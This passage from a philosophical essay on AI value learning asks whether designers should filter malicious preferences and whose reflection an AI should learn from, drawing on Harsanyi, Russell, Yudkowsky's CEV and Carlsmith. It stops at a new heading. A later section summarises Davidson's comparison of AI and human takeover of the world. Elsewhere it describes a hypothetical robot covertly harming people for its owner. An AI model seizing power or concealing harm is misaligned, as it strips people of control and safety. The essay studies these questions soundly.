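A designer who has read this far might decide not to judge at all. She could build the official's U_H exactly as the procedure prescribes and say that she has only reported what he wants. There is a short argument against her:

1. The synthesis passes no moral judgement on the official's preferences.
2. An AI that maximises U_H acts on his cruelty.
3. So whoever deploys the AI cannot claim to have only recorded a preference.

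The first premise is roughly true of Armstrong's procedure. Someone could dispute it on the grounds that any such procedure needs normative assumptions, or that the designer chooses the default settings. But this objection would not help the designer, because if the synthesis contains moral judgements, she was never neutral.

The second premise needs a qualification, because the AI may never do anything cruel if other preferences outweigh the cruelty, as compassion does in Bela's case once he knows the truth about the thefts. In the official's case nothing outweighs it, so the AI keeps the taps dry. The conclusion then follows almost at once, because whoever runs such an AI preserves the official's preference as well as recording it.

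The designer knows what the official's wish is before she switches the AI on, and the AI has to understand that wish in detail to plan for it. She might compare herself to a telephone company, which carries blackmailers' calls without taking part in blackmail, but the company doesn't listen to the calls or help improve the threats.

Yudkowsky rejects a similar excuse. He imagines giving Fred a genie that would explain why a wish was dangerous but would still carry it out if Fred insisted. He sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". He also asks whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred, and says he would refuse either way because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. A designer can likewise accept that dry taps would help the official, in the sense of giving him what he wants, and still refuse to bring them about.

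#### The case for restraint

The argument shows that she is responsible for what she deploys, but not that she should correct the official. A serious objection to correcting him is that if she changes his preferences until she approves of them, the result is her values presented as his, and she may be the one who is wrong. If the official's cousin, who shares his contempt for the foreigners, were designing an AI for a nurse who brings them water, he might regard her compassion as the flaw and remove it.

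In a very simple model, the designer either leaves a subject's values about some question alone or replaces them with her own. The subject's values about it are decent with probability s, and the designer's with probability d, so replacing them improves the chance of a decent result only if d is greater than s. If she knows nothing about the subject, she has little reason to think d is greater. For the official, s is close to zero on questions about foreigners, because everybody knows what he wants. But the cousin would do the same calculation about the nurse and be just as confident that replacing the nurse's values would improve the chance of a decent result.

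To think about rules that flawed people will also use, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an, but he would never take that advice. They need advice that they would be willing to follow themselves and that could save someone from deep errors he doesn't know he is making. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in his extrapolation.

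"Correct whatever you find immoral" does badly by this standard, because the terrorists would use it to correct tolerance. "Preserve whatever your subject wants" also does badly, because each side would be horrified that the other's machine was serving a murderer. A rule against using the machine to harm people who have had no say in it does better. The terrorists might not want to follow this rule themselves, but they would certainly want the American to.

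That rule also leaves the official's mind alone. The designer would have to decide what sort of man he should be if she wanted to make him love foreigners, and there is a strong case for restraint about that. She can refuse him a machine that keeps them thirsty if she is confident only that they should not go thirsty for his satisfaction. He can go on despising them, and he loses only a very powerful assistant. Yudkowsky recommends a similar asymmetry for wishes extrapolated so far that people today can't understand them. He would be much more willing to let such wishes prevent things than make things happen.

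But refusals can add up to a great deal of power. If a few companies build all the capable systems and their designers refuse the same requests, those designers in effect decide what everyone else may get done. Armstrong asks designers to notice when they are overriding the subject, which helps but isn't enough, because the official and the foreigners can't argue with a decision they have never heard about. The designer should also publish what her system will refuse to do, so that people who think she is the one with the moral flaw can object.

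## Excluding malicious preferences

Refusing to give the official an AI that keeps foreigners thirsty deals only with his case. A designer could also adopt a general rule that her systems give no weight to anyone's wish for another person to suffer. The rule would apply to a cruel person no matter how long he had reflected, and it wouldn't need his agreement.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a rule of this kind in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). As a utilitarian, he thought that moral decisions should maximise social utility, which he based on people's "true" preferences. These are the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose, which is very close to the idea of an idealised self. Harsanyi still excluded some true preferences from social utility, and he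 listed sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Evidently he did not expect information and careful reasoning to get rid of them.

Harsanyi argues that a utilitarian considers other people's wishes out of goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help him hurt somebody else out of spite. The malicious person stays in the moral community, Harsanyi adds, "but not with his whole personality", so his wishes about schools and roads still count. This is milder than Dale and Saad's suggestion to leave out everything a thoroughly prejudiced person wants.

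Suppose ten people gather to watch a man in pain. Each onlooker gains 1 unit of utility from his pain, and he loses 8. The plain sum is 10 − 8 = +2, so a utilitarian who counts everything has to approve of the cruelty. That sum also depends on the size of the crowd. It would be −1 with seven onlookers and +992 with a thousand. If the onlookers' malicious pleasure doesn't count, the sum is −8 however many people watch.

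Some utilitarians would count the onlookers' pleasure, and Harsanyi, who would not, cites J. J. C. Smart as an example. They can argue that pleasure counts whatever causes it, and that real crowds seldom enjoy cruelty enough to outweigh the victim's suffering. In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) thinks it is not enough to rely on vicious preferences happening to be uncommon. Relying on this would be especially risky with a powerful AI, which could find victims for large audiences if that raised total utility.

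Harsanyi's rule seems to go further than his reason for it. Suppose the man is an actor who feels nothing, and the onlookers only believe that he is in pain. They still gain 1 each and nobody is hurt, but the rule excludes their enjoyment because it is sadistic. A designer who preferred to follow the reason could exclude only wishes that can't be satisfied unless someone suffers. Armstrong's altruist with murderous tendencies could then keep his violent games.

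### Russell's coefficient

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, writes down what it means to care about someone else, or to hate them. Let w_A be Alice's own wellbeing, which covers things like food, shelter and safety, and let w_B be Bob's. Their utilities are:

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

The coefficient C_AB measures how much Alice cares about Bob. If it is positive, his wellbeing makes her happier, and if it is zero, she is completely selfish. If it is negative, she is happier when he is worse off, even when nothing in her own life has changed. Russell calls this negative altruism.

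An AI that serves both of them might maximise the sum of their utilities, which is:

U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

The sum multiplies Bob's wellbeing by one plus Alice's coefficient for him. The same rule applies to the victim, for whom each onlooker has a coefficient of −1/8 because each gains 1 when he loses 8. Ten onlookers bring his multiplier down to 1 − 10/8 = −1/4, so the total is −1/4 × −8 = +2. Because the multiplier is negative, the total rises whenever the victim feels worse, and the AI would have a reason to go on hurting him. If the designer sets the onlookers' coefficients to zero, his multiplier returns to 1 and the total falls to −8.

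Russell thinks AI researchers should generally not decide what people's preferences ought to be. He makes an exception for malicious preferences and agrees with Harsanyi that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales".

Russell also points out that a machine can learn a preference without adopting it. A robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what the family will want to eat without becoming a vegetarian, and with its owner's permission it will cook meat for the neighbours. Similarly, a suitably designed machine could learn all about the preferences of sadists without behaving sadistically. But this protects victims less than it might seem to, because a robot could carry out a cruel plan without any taste for cruelty. Russell describes a robot called Robbie that serves only its owner, Harriet. If Harriet is a sadist, Robbie looks for ways of hurting people that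 are legal or that nobody will detect, then reports back so that she can enjoy the harm. Robbie only has to give weight to her sadism to do this, so the designer has to make sure it gives that preference no weight.

### Kind wishes about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He wanted to exclude all external preferences, both malicious ones and kind ones such as a mother's hope that her son will do well. If they were counted, people whom others favour would in effect count more than once.

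Suppose an AI has to divide ten units of goods between Alice and Bob. Each person's wellbeing is the square root of their share, so each extra unit helps less than the last. If neither cares about the other, the sum is highest when each gets 5. If Bob comes to care about Alice as much as he cares about himself, so that C_BA = 1, while she remains selfish, the sum gives her wellbeing twice the weight of his, and the AI gives her 8 and him 2.

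Russell considers the complaint that Bob does worse merely because he is nicer. He answers that in his simple model Bob would be at peace with this result and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself. If that sounds unrealistic, he says, imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. But in the example used here, Bob would not be at peace with the result. His utility is √2 + √8, or about 4.2, when he gets 2 and Alice gets 8, and it would be about 4.5 if they shared equally. He wanted her wellbeing to count as much as his own, but the AI counts it twice, once in her utility and once in his.

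Dworkin's worry about double counting is justified when an AI adds up many people's utilities. If the AI ignored every external preference, it would divide the goods equally, which Bob would prefer.

The same rule would work very badly for an AI that learns from one person. Bela's compassion for his neighbours is an external preference, and so is the official's generosity to his countrymen. An AI that removed these preferences would keep only each man's selfish ones, and would have no reason to help anyone else. Harsanyi's narrower rule is much better for a single subject.

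### Where to put the filter

Goodin distinguishes filtering what goes into a decision from filtering what comes out. Legal rights mostly do the second, because they forbid certain results whatever people want. Dworkin relied on rights partly because a legislator who ignored voters' external preferences would soon lose their votes. Goodin would rather filter the preferences themselves. He argues that a state insults its citizens as soon as it weighs other people's wish to degrade them, even if a right later blocks the result.

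The designer of an AI doesn't face re-election, and she can filter out malice at any of several stages. The table shows what happens to Anton once he knows that his neighbours are not thieves. His malice has a weight of 5 and his compassion a weight of 3.

| Where the filter acts | Drive out | Leave alone | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| On his separate preferences, before the synthesis | −3 | 0 | 3 |
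| On the finished totals, after the synthesis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only when combining people, with Anton as the sole subject | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A filter applied before the synthesis removes Anton's malice and leaves his compassion, so he helps his neighbours. After the synthesis, his compassion has already cancelled part of his malice, leaving a net preference for his neighbours to suffer. A filter applied only to the totals can at most make him indifferent to them.

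That is a strong reason to filter early, but an early filter misses any malice that develops later. For example, a young theologian who wishes nobody harm might conclude after years of reflection, as Jonathan Edwards did, that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the torments of the damned, and he might begin to look forward to rejoicing himself. An early filter would have found nothing to remove. A designer could have the AI filter again at the end, provided it had kept a record of the separate preferences behind each total. The AI could then remove the new malice without losing the compassion that had been offsetting it.

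Armstrong would exclude malicious preferences even later. In his agenda, he says he could have sorted preferences into altruistic, selfish and anti-altruistic ones, but chose not to because he wanted the process to account for most such distinctions. In section 4.3, he suggests removing the anti-altruistic ones before combining many people's utility functions into a global one. Harsanyi similarly idealises each person's preferences first, then drops the malicious ones when defining social utility.

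The choice makes sense if U_H is meant to describe one person faithfully. Armstrong says the agenda's sole purpose is to synthesise individual utility functions, which others can then use in various ways. Some of those uses, such as protecting the foreigners from the official, require a U_H that includes the official's malice. But the filter applies only when utility functions are combined, so it would not affect an AI that maximises the official's U_H alone. Whoever deploys such an AI would have to add their own filter.

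### How counting malice rewards it

Armstrong also writes in section 4.3 that there are strong game-theoretical reasons to remove anti-altruistic preferences. He does not explain them there, but the division of goods between Alice and Bob suggests what such an argument could be.

Suppose both start out selfish and know that an AI is about to measure their preferences and divide the ten units. The table shows what each would receive if the AI counted hatred in full.

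| Alice's coefficient for Bob | Bob's coefficient for Alice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice learns to hate Bob a little, the AI halves the weight it gives to his wellbeing, and her share rises from 5 to 8. She therefore has a selfish motive to acquire the hatred, and Bob has the same motive to hate her. If both do so, their shares are equal again, but each now resents what the other has. If they keep trying to outdo each other until both coefficients fall below −1, the AI gives negative weight to both people's wellbeing and does best by letting the goods rot.

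Alice may not have to hate anyone. She could tell Bob that she will learn to hate him unless he gives her 2 of his 5 units. He would keep 3 if he agreed and get 2 if she carried out the threat, so he might well agree. An AI that ignored negative coefficients would give each of them 5 whatever they felt, so the threat would not work.

Political movements can encourage hatred over several years, and parents can teach it to their children, but people can't usually start hating someone at will. A machine's preferences might be easier to alter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. It suggests that making AI systems less spiteful could reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict involving them.

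This argument has an advantage over Harsanyi's because it doesn't depend on sympathy. Even two unpleasant people could see that they would both be better off if the AI ignored their hatred. But the argument doesn't apply to an AI with a single subject, since the official has nobody to outbid. It also proves more than Armstrong needs, because it applies to love as well as hatred. Bob lost three units through his devotion to Alice, just as he did through her hatred of him, so an AI that excluded hatred but still counted love would give people a motive to care less about one another. Dworkin's wider exclusion would remove that motive too.

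Excluding malice does not stop other kinds of cheating. Alice might get more by persuading the AI that she enjoys everything ten times as intensely as Bob does. One way to limit this, which Russell mentions, is to put everyone on the same scale, with immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1.

### Rivals, envy and punishment

A filter has to recognise malice, and the boundary is often unclear. A baker who wants to outsell her rival wants something that will hurt him, and so does a baker who hopes her rival's oven will burn down. Harsanyi excludes "clearly antisocial preferences", which leaves the unclear ones undecided. In a note, he regrets that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought people need to respect only one another's legitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step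 forward.

A partial test for malice is to ask what a person would want if the harm disappeared. If the rival happily closed his bakery for a better job, the first baker would be delighted and the second would feel cheated. This matches Russell's distinction between greed, where Alice is content to shrink Bob's share to enlarge her own, and negative altruism, where she enjoys his loss.

Real motives are often mixed. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children. When Sachs said how sad he must be, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children too. Russell thinks this sort of feeling is far more common than outright sadism. He also notes how much people want things that are valuable partly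 because others don't have them, such as an Olympic medal. An athlete can't want to win without wanting everyone else to lose, yet hardly anyone would call that malice.

Russell gives a second formula, which he describes as somewhat oversimplified, to show what envy and pride do to Alice's utility. E_AB is her envy of Bob and P_AB is her pride in being better off than he is:

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B − E_AB (w_B − w_A) + P_AB (w_A − w_B)

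= (1 + E_AB + P_AB) w_A + (C_AB − E_AB − P_AB) w_B

In the second line, envy and pride both reduce the weight on Bob's wellbeing, just as malice would. Suppose Alice has a coefficient of 0.5 for caring about Bob, 0.15 for envy and 0.1 for pride. Her utility is then 1.25 w_A + 0.25 w_B. Dividing this by 1.25 gives w_A + 0.2 w_B and doesn't change her choices. She therefore chooses as she would if she cared about Bob with a coefficient of 0.2 and had no envy or pride.

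Russell warns that these two Alices are hard to tell apart, though filtering would affect them differently. If the AI removes the first Alice's envy and pride, her concern for Bob rises to 0.5. The second Alice has no envy or pride to remove, so her concern stays at 0.2. The AI would have to look beyond Alice's choices to decide which Alice it was dealing with, as it did with the father who hit his son. Russell is also unsure that designers should ignore pride and envy completely, because their milder forms (self-respect and admiration for others) may be essential to people's self-esteem.

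The landlord who keeps finding excuses to turn foreigners away raises another difficulty. Suppose he tells the AI that he wants a building where he feels at home, and that he doesn't feel at home among foreigners. This wish is about his own life, and he might be happy for them to find good flats elsewhere, but he has it only because he looks down on them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a problem in their own right. If the filter leaves such wishes in, the foreigners still can't rent the flat, but to take them out, the AI has to judge why people like the company they like, and it will sometimes be wrong about someone who is only shy.

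Punishment divides people for a different reason. A woman wants the man who burgled her house to go to prison. If she wants to prevent more burglaries, she would be satisfied with anything else that stopped him, and a filter should leave her wish alone. But she may want him to suffer because he deserves it. Russell counts this kind of revenge as malice. He grants that it helps keep people in line, but thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well while counting harm to the offender as bad. Someone who believes in retribution will say that giving offenders what they deserve is justice, and that Russell has settled an old moral dispute by classifying the other side's view as a vice.

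That complaint seems fair. A designer could partly address it by letting the courts decide what the burglar deserves, since he can answer the charge there, and by giving no extra weight to how much his victim would enjoy the sentence. If the designer instead exempted all wishes for deserved suffering from the filter, any bigot could evade it by saying that his victims deserve to suffer.

### Whether the rule depends on the subject's own values

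People whose preferences a filter removes may object that the filter reflects only the designer's morality. Goodin tries to answer this objection by finding grounds for exclusion in people's own preferences.

A malicious preference is simplest to exclude when the person already disowns it, as Anton would if he were ashamed of his malice. People may also agree to give up their nasty preferences about others if others do the same. A similar bargain would save Alice and Bob from their contest in hatred.

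Goodin's argument about sadists is more ingenious. He borrows it from Hegel's account of a master who gets no satisfaction from his slave's respect, because he regards the slave as a thing. Jon Elster compares this to a country that receives diplomatic recognition from its own colony. Goodin suggests that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society grants men a greater dignity. If public policy stopped respecting that dignity, the sadist would lose what made the kick enjoyable. The sadist therefore implicitly prefers policies that protect his victims, whatever he says he wants.

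Perhaps some sadists are like this, but a sadist could consistently want a legal exception for himself while everyone else respects the man's dignity. The official wants the foreigners' taps to stay dry, and he can get that without anyone recognising their dignity. He isn't ashamed of wanting this either, and the foreigners are too weak for him to need a bargain with them. Goodin admits that there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority will never need. In his view, only moral principles that people have made their own can explain why majorities put up with rules protecting such groups.

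So in the official's case, the exclusion is a moral judgement made from outside. The designer should say so, although leaving his contempt in would not have made her neutral. Her rule is at least harder to misuse than permission to correct whatever she finds immoral. To use it against the nurse who brings the foreigners water, the official's cousin would have to claim that the nurse secretly hates her own people, and others could look for evidence of that.

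### Harm without malice

Even a perfect filter for malicious preferences would allow much harm. Russell imagines a Harriet who is merely indifferent to other people. Her robot, Robbie, delays a plane carrying the secretary-general of the United Nations so that she won't miss her wedding anniversary dinner. On the way home from the supermarket, he walks past someone having a heart attack because her ice cream might melt. Harriet has no desire for these people to suffer, so the filter has nothing to remove.

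Russell doubts that laws would be enough to control such a machine, since it would find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. Making Harriet liable for everything Robbie does might only lead him to act in ways nobody could detect.

The case of the onlookers has a version without malice. Ten shareholders each gain 1 because their factory cheaply dumps its waste in a river, and a villager who drinks from the river loses 8. The sum is again +2, and the filter doesn't change it because no one's preference is malicious. It is less clear here that the sum is always wrong, because most people would accept a useful road even if its noise annoyed one household. But if the villager is losing her health, many people would say that she has a right to clean water however many shareholders there are. Such a right can block harm from greed as well as malice, because it forbids the result whatever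 the motive. A designer has good reason to use both rights and the filter on malicious preferences.

The official's case shows that an exclusion may achieve little by itself. Suppose the designer removes his contempt completely, so that his coefficient for the foreigners rises from below zero to zero. He is now indifferent to whether they have running water. If the pipes are free, his U_H gives the AI no reason to lay them or to refrain. If they cost any money that could go towards a school for his countrymen, the AI builds the school instead.

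The foreigners will get water only if their own wish for it counts. Russell reaches much the same conclusion about Robbie, finding it difficult to make an AI loyal to one owner work at all unless it also considers what other people want.

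## Choosing whose reflection an AI learns from

If the foreigners get water only when their own wish for it counts, the designer may do better to have the AI learn from other people than to keep trying to idealise the official. She could choose one decent person, everyone, or a group she trusts, or she could write down the ideals she wants the AI to follow.

### One person

Suppose she replaces the official with the nurse who carries water to the foreigners, and a very powerful AI brings about whatever the nurse would want after full reflection. The foreigners would have running water, but it is less clear that anyone else would enjoy living in the rest of the nurse's ideal world.

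In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies to human beings an argument that people usually make about machines. Writers on AI safety often imagine an AI that cares only about paperclips and turns the whole universe into them. Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile, so a future lacking just one of the things people care about could be worthless even if it had all the others. The best formal support Carlsmith has seen for this is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two sets of values can lead to the same choice in nearly every ordinary situation but to completely different choices once something very powerful searches a much larger range of options for the highest-scoring one.

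Suppose Ada values only happiness. Ben values both happiness and contact with reality, and scores a life by whichever it has less of.

| Life | Happiness | Contact with reality | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull job and few friends | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A good job and close friends | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A flourishing society that an AI helps to build | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A permanent, blissful illusion | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

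Ada and Ben agree about everything as long as only the first two lives are possible. But an AI that maximised Ada's score would choose the illusion, which Ben thinks is worse than the dull job.

Some of Carlsmith's friends have values rather like Ada's. He also mentions two kinds of utilitarian who have a lot in common, including the blogs they read. With unlimited power, one kind would fill the universe with bliss, while the other, who cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty. Borrowing a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, he likens familiar moral questions to the stretch of the San Francisco area's railway between Balboa Park and West Oakland, where passengers can take any line because all the trains go the same way. Further on, the lines split, with one going to Richmond and another going in the opposite direction to Warm Springs.

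Ada and Ben might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Someone with a false belief about the world tends to make predictions that fail, but someone with coherent bad values gets no similar sign of error. Yudkowsky uses this point to explain why an AI could end up with any values, and Carlsmith asks why it would not also apply to people. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even two people with identical characters can want different futures.

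Someone who took this argument all the way would trust nobody else with great power, or even themselves next week, since something as minor as reading a book might have changed them slightly by then. Carlsmith explores this view but doesn't accept it. He thinks its assumptions are questionable, and that a great many people would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips. The example of Ada and Ben supports him to some extent, because their disagreement is disastrous only if the AI pursues the highest possible score. If it stopped at the flourishing society, both of them would be delighted.

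One reader of the essay also pointed out that if a person were harmed whenever others with different values gained power, ordinary population growth would harm them too. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of the power. This is a good reply to anyone who fears other people in general, but it doesn't show that putting one of them in charge of everything would be safe, because people in a crowded world still need one another's cooperation.

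Another reader imagined people who want tasty food for themselves and do not care whether anyone else starves. All of them could still support an AI that feeds everyone. A third reader suggested that one person's values can include a concern for whatever other people want. If Ada cares about what Ben wants, her ideal future will not trap him in an illusion. Most people probably have some of this concern, though the official has it only for his countrymen. A designer looking for a single person for the AI to learn from should look for someone who has a lot of it.

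#### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize control of the world with an AI that seizes control for itself. He leans towards the view that the person might be the more dangerous ruler, though he describes his note as rough.

Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards selfishness when nobody notices. Developers can watch an AI much more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. But the relevant comparison is between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power, and he thinks both groups are likely to be worse than average.

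A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Ten people and ten AIs each get a score for how good a future they would create, and only those who score below 3 would seize power.

| | Eight of them score | Two of them score | Average of all ten | Average of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| AIs | 9 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

The AIs are better on average, but the ones that seize power are much worse, because AIs vary more than people do. Davidson accepts that this counts against AI, but he doubts that a single score for goodness determines who seizes power. He thinks it depends more on whether someone respects laws and other people's freedom than on the future they hope to create. So an AI could have good aims and still take over because its developers failed to make it cooperative.

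He worries about people for a different reason. Those who would seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely to be true of an AI. But a ruler with unlimited wealth and nothing to fear would have fewer practical reasons to hurt anybody.

Davidson's evidence that AIs are "really nice and ethical" comes from the chatbots of early 2025. He acknowledges that later systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward them for getting things done, and that such systems might waste much of the future on things nobody values. The experiments in which training on insecure code made models malicious also give some reason to doubt that an AI would never be cruel. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that various people had already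 considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. The commenter also thought many readers had misread the "might" in the title as "would".

Whichever takeover is worse, a designer should take Davidson's point about selection seriously. The only person a powerful AI learns from will seldom be chosen at random. They are more likely to have wanted the position or paid for it, which makes the official a more plausible candidate than the nurse.

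### Everyone

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would include every living person. An AI would work out what humankind would want under certain conditions, and act only where people's wishes agreed well enough. The table lists the conditions in Yudkowsky's words, with the likely effect of each on the official.

| Condition | What the AI does | Effect on the official |
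|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Corrects factual mistakes. Someone who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond really wants box B if the diamond is there. | None, because he knows the facts |
| "thought faster" | Works out what people would conclude with more time or intelligence | He may find a cheaper way to keep the taps dry |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Takes account of how people want to improve | None, because he has no wish to change |
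| "had grown up farther together" | Includes the effect of living and arguing with others, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell | Uncertain, and it depends on the company |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leaves options open where it can't predict what people would decide | His wish counts for less if his future is hard to predict |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Acts on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose | His wish has to compete with everyone else's |
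| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Leaves out desires that people don't want it to count | None, because he wants his contempt to count |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Lets humanity's wishes rewrite or replace the whole procedure | Other people could decide to exclude his contempt |

Most of these conditions idealise one person at a time, and do as little for the official as the methods in earlier sections did. The foreigners' main protection is the condition that wishes cohere. Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean agreement between people, whereas the coherence of U_H is consistency within one person.

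Whether wishes cohere depends on more than how many people hold them. A wish counts for more if people hold it strongly and for less if it is muddled, Yudkowsky's word for self-contradictory. His example is somebody who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. He thinks a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If each strong wish counts as 8 and each weak one as 1, the minority wins by 80 to 60. Blocking something should also take less agreement than making it happen.

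Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind about these rules before he published them. Rules that demand a lot of agreement might prevent people from improving on whatever the programmers first wrote, so he came to see them as optional. He also meant CEV only as a starting point, used to find out what arrangement people would want, which might be quite different from CEV.

#### Why Yudkowsky includes bad people

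Yudkowsky objects to leaving the worst people out, though it would seem safer, because the programmers would have to decide who those people are, and he gives programmers no special moral standing. Anyone left out would also have a good reason to fight over who gets to build the AI.

Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that an AI should extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred. Anyone who suggests this has already used a human mind to judge that compassion is better. He wants the AI to find that ability to judge in everyone and extrapolate it. People who fear what the rest of humanity would want usually picture some horrible future and recoil from it, and he thinks the AI should learn from this recoil. That is a good answer for anyone who does recoil, but the official can picture the dry taps without discomfort.

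The AI could instead give each person their own wish separately. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because people could never undo it. People who decide together can later choose to go their separate ways, but if the programmers begin by separating them, they fix the rules for how one person's wishes may affect another's, and no one will be able to correct a mistake in those rules. In his example, an AI that considered only a six-month-old baby's own wishes might turn it into something very unlike an adult human, because the plan that babies should grow up belongs to their parents.

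Yudkowsky also expects kind wishes to support one another more than cruel ones do. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so theirs added up. Cruel wishes do cancel out when groups hate each other about equally, but when several groups despise the same people, their contempt adds up too.

#### Rare vices and common ones

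One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV is to discover which of today's normal practices people will later regard with horror, as they now regard slavery. The candidates he suggests include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. So it seems fair to ask what CEV would have done in a society that kept slaves.

Imagine such a society with 90 free people and 10 enslaved people. Each free person supports or opposes slavery with a strength of 2, because it affects them only a little, and each enslaved person opposes it with a strength of 9. Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so the table adds up the strengths on each side.

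| Free people who support slavery after reflection | Does the AI count the enslaved? | For slavery | Against slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 90 | Yes | 10 | 260 |
| 90 of 90 | No | 180 | 0 |
| 90 of 90 | Yes | 180 | 90 |
| 60 of 90 | No | 120 | 60 |
| 60 of 90 | Yes | 120 | 150 |

If support for slavery is rare, other people's wishes outweigh it, and the AI doesn't have to reform any slave-holders. The official's contempt would disappear in the same way if few people shared it. But if all the free people support slavery, it wins even when the AI counts the enslaved. For slavery to lose, reflection has to turn more than a quarter of the free people against it if the AI counts everyone, or more than half if the AI counts only the free.

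Including the victims is therefore a safeguard, but it depends on how strongly they object. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who has never known freedom may have learnt not to hope for it. If the enslaved people's opposition fell from 9 to 3, the total against slavery in the last row would be 90, and slavery would win. Full information and further thought might restore their opposition, but the AI would have to understand oppression well enough to predict this.

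Even in the last row, 150 against 120 is hardly strong agreement. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's description might conclude that the society has no coherent wish about slavery, and do nothing. It would then neither introduce slavery where there was none nor end it where it existed. The official benefits from the same bias toward the status quo, since the foreigners have no pipes yet. One could reply that abolition only prevents people from holding slaves next year, and that prevention needs less agreement. That is reasonable, but a slave-holder would call abolition a drastic intervention, and someone has to decide which description the AI should use.

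Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would be nice after extrapolation. Selfishness would keep the others from voting to make themselves miserable, but they might vote to let anybody with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Those minds couldn't object to the vote because they wouldn't exist yet. The selfish majority might also vote to exclude the nice 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility", but he still refuses to have the programmers forbid it in advance, because they would then be imposing their own answer. They may decline to run the AI, or they may give someone else an off switch.

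This is a weak point in the proposal. If the programmers may switch off a future that permits torture, they are already relying on their own moral judgement, and it is hard to see why doing so earlier would be so much worse. Yudkowsky's best reply is that a veto gives them much less influence over the future than a free choice of rules would.

#### If people agree only in part

The slave-holding society also shows how much depends on whether reflection would lead people to similar views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, takes up this question. An earlier essay in the series argued that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value people could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this doesn't make such a future unlikely if people deliberately aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that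 flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

The comparison is encouraging, but engineers can discover their mistakes more easily than moral reformers can. A badly designed aeroplane doesn't fly, whatever its designer thinks of it, but a society can misjudge slavery for centuries while its richest members profit from the mistake. So good intentions are probably not enough unless people also have some way to find out that they are wrong, such as listening to those they have enslaved.

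In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill also asks how far compromise and trade could help if people with very different moral views never fully agreed. Suppose 25 of the 90 free people oppose slavery strongly enough to pay 40 coins each. Together they would pay 1,000 coins, enough to free all ten enslaved people at 100 coins each. A slave-holder who cares only about profit would accept, and no one would have to change their values.

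Trade works less well with someone like the official, who enjoys the harm itself and might ask an enormous price. It can also reward cruelty, because a trader could capture more people to sell them their freedom. And unless someone else pays on their behalf, the victims need something to offer. The foreigners in the province have almost no power, and Carlsmith thinks that good people and good values need a share of it to protect themselves, though they do not have to rule.

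### A selected group

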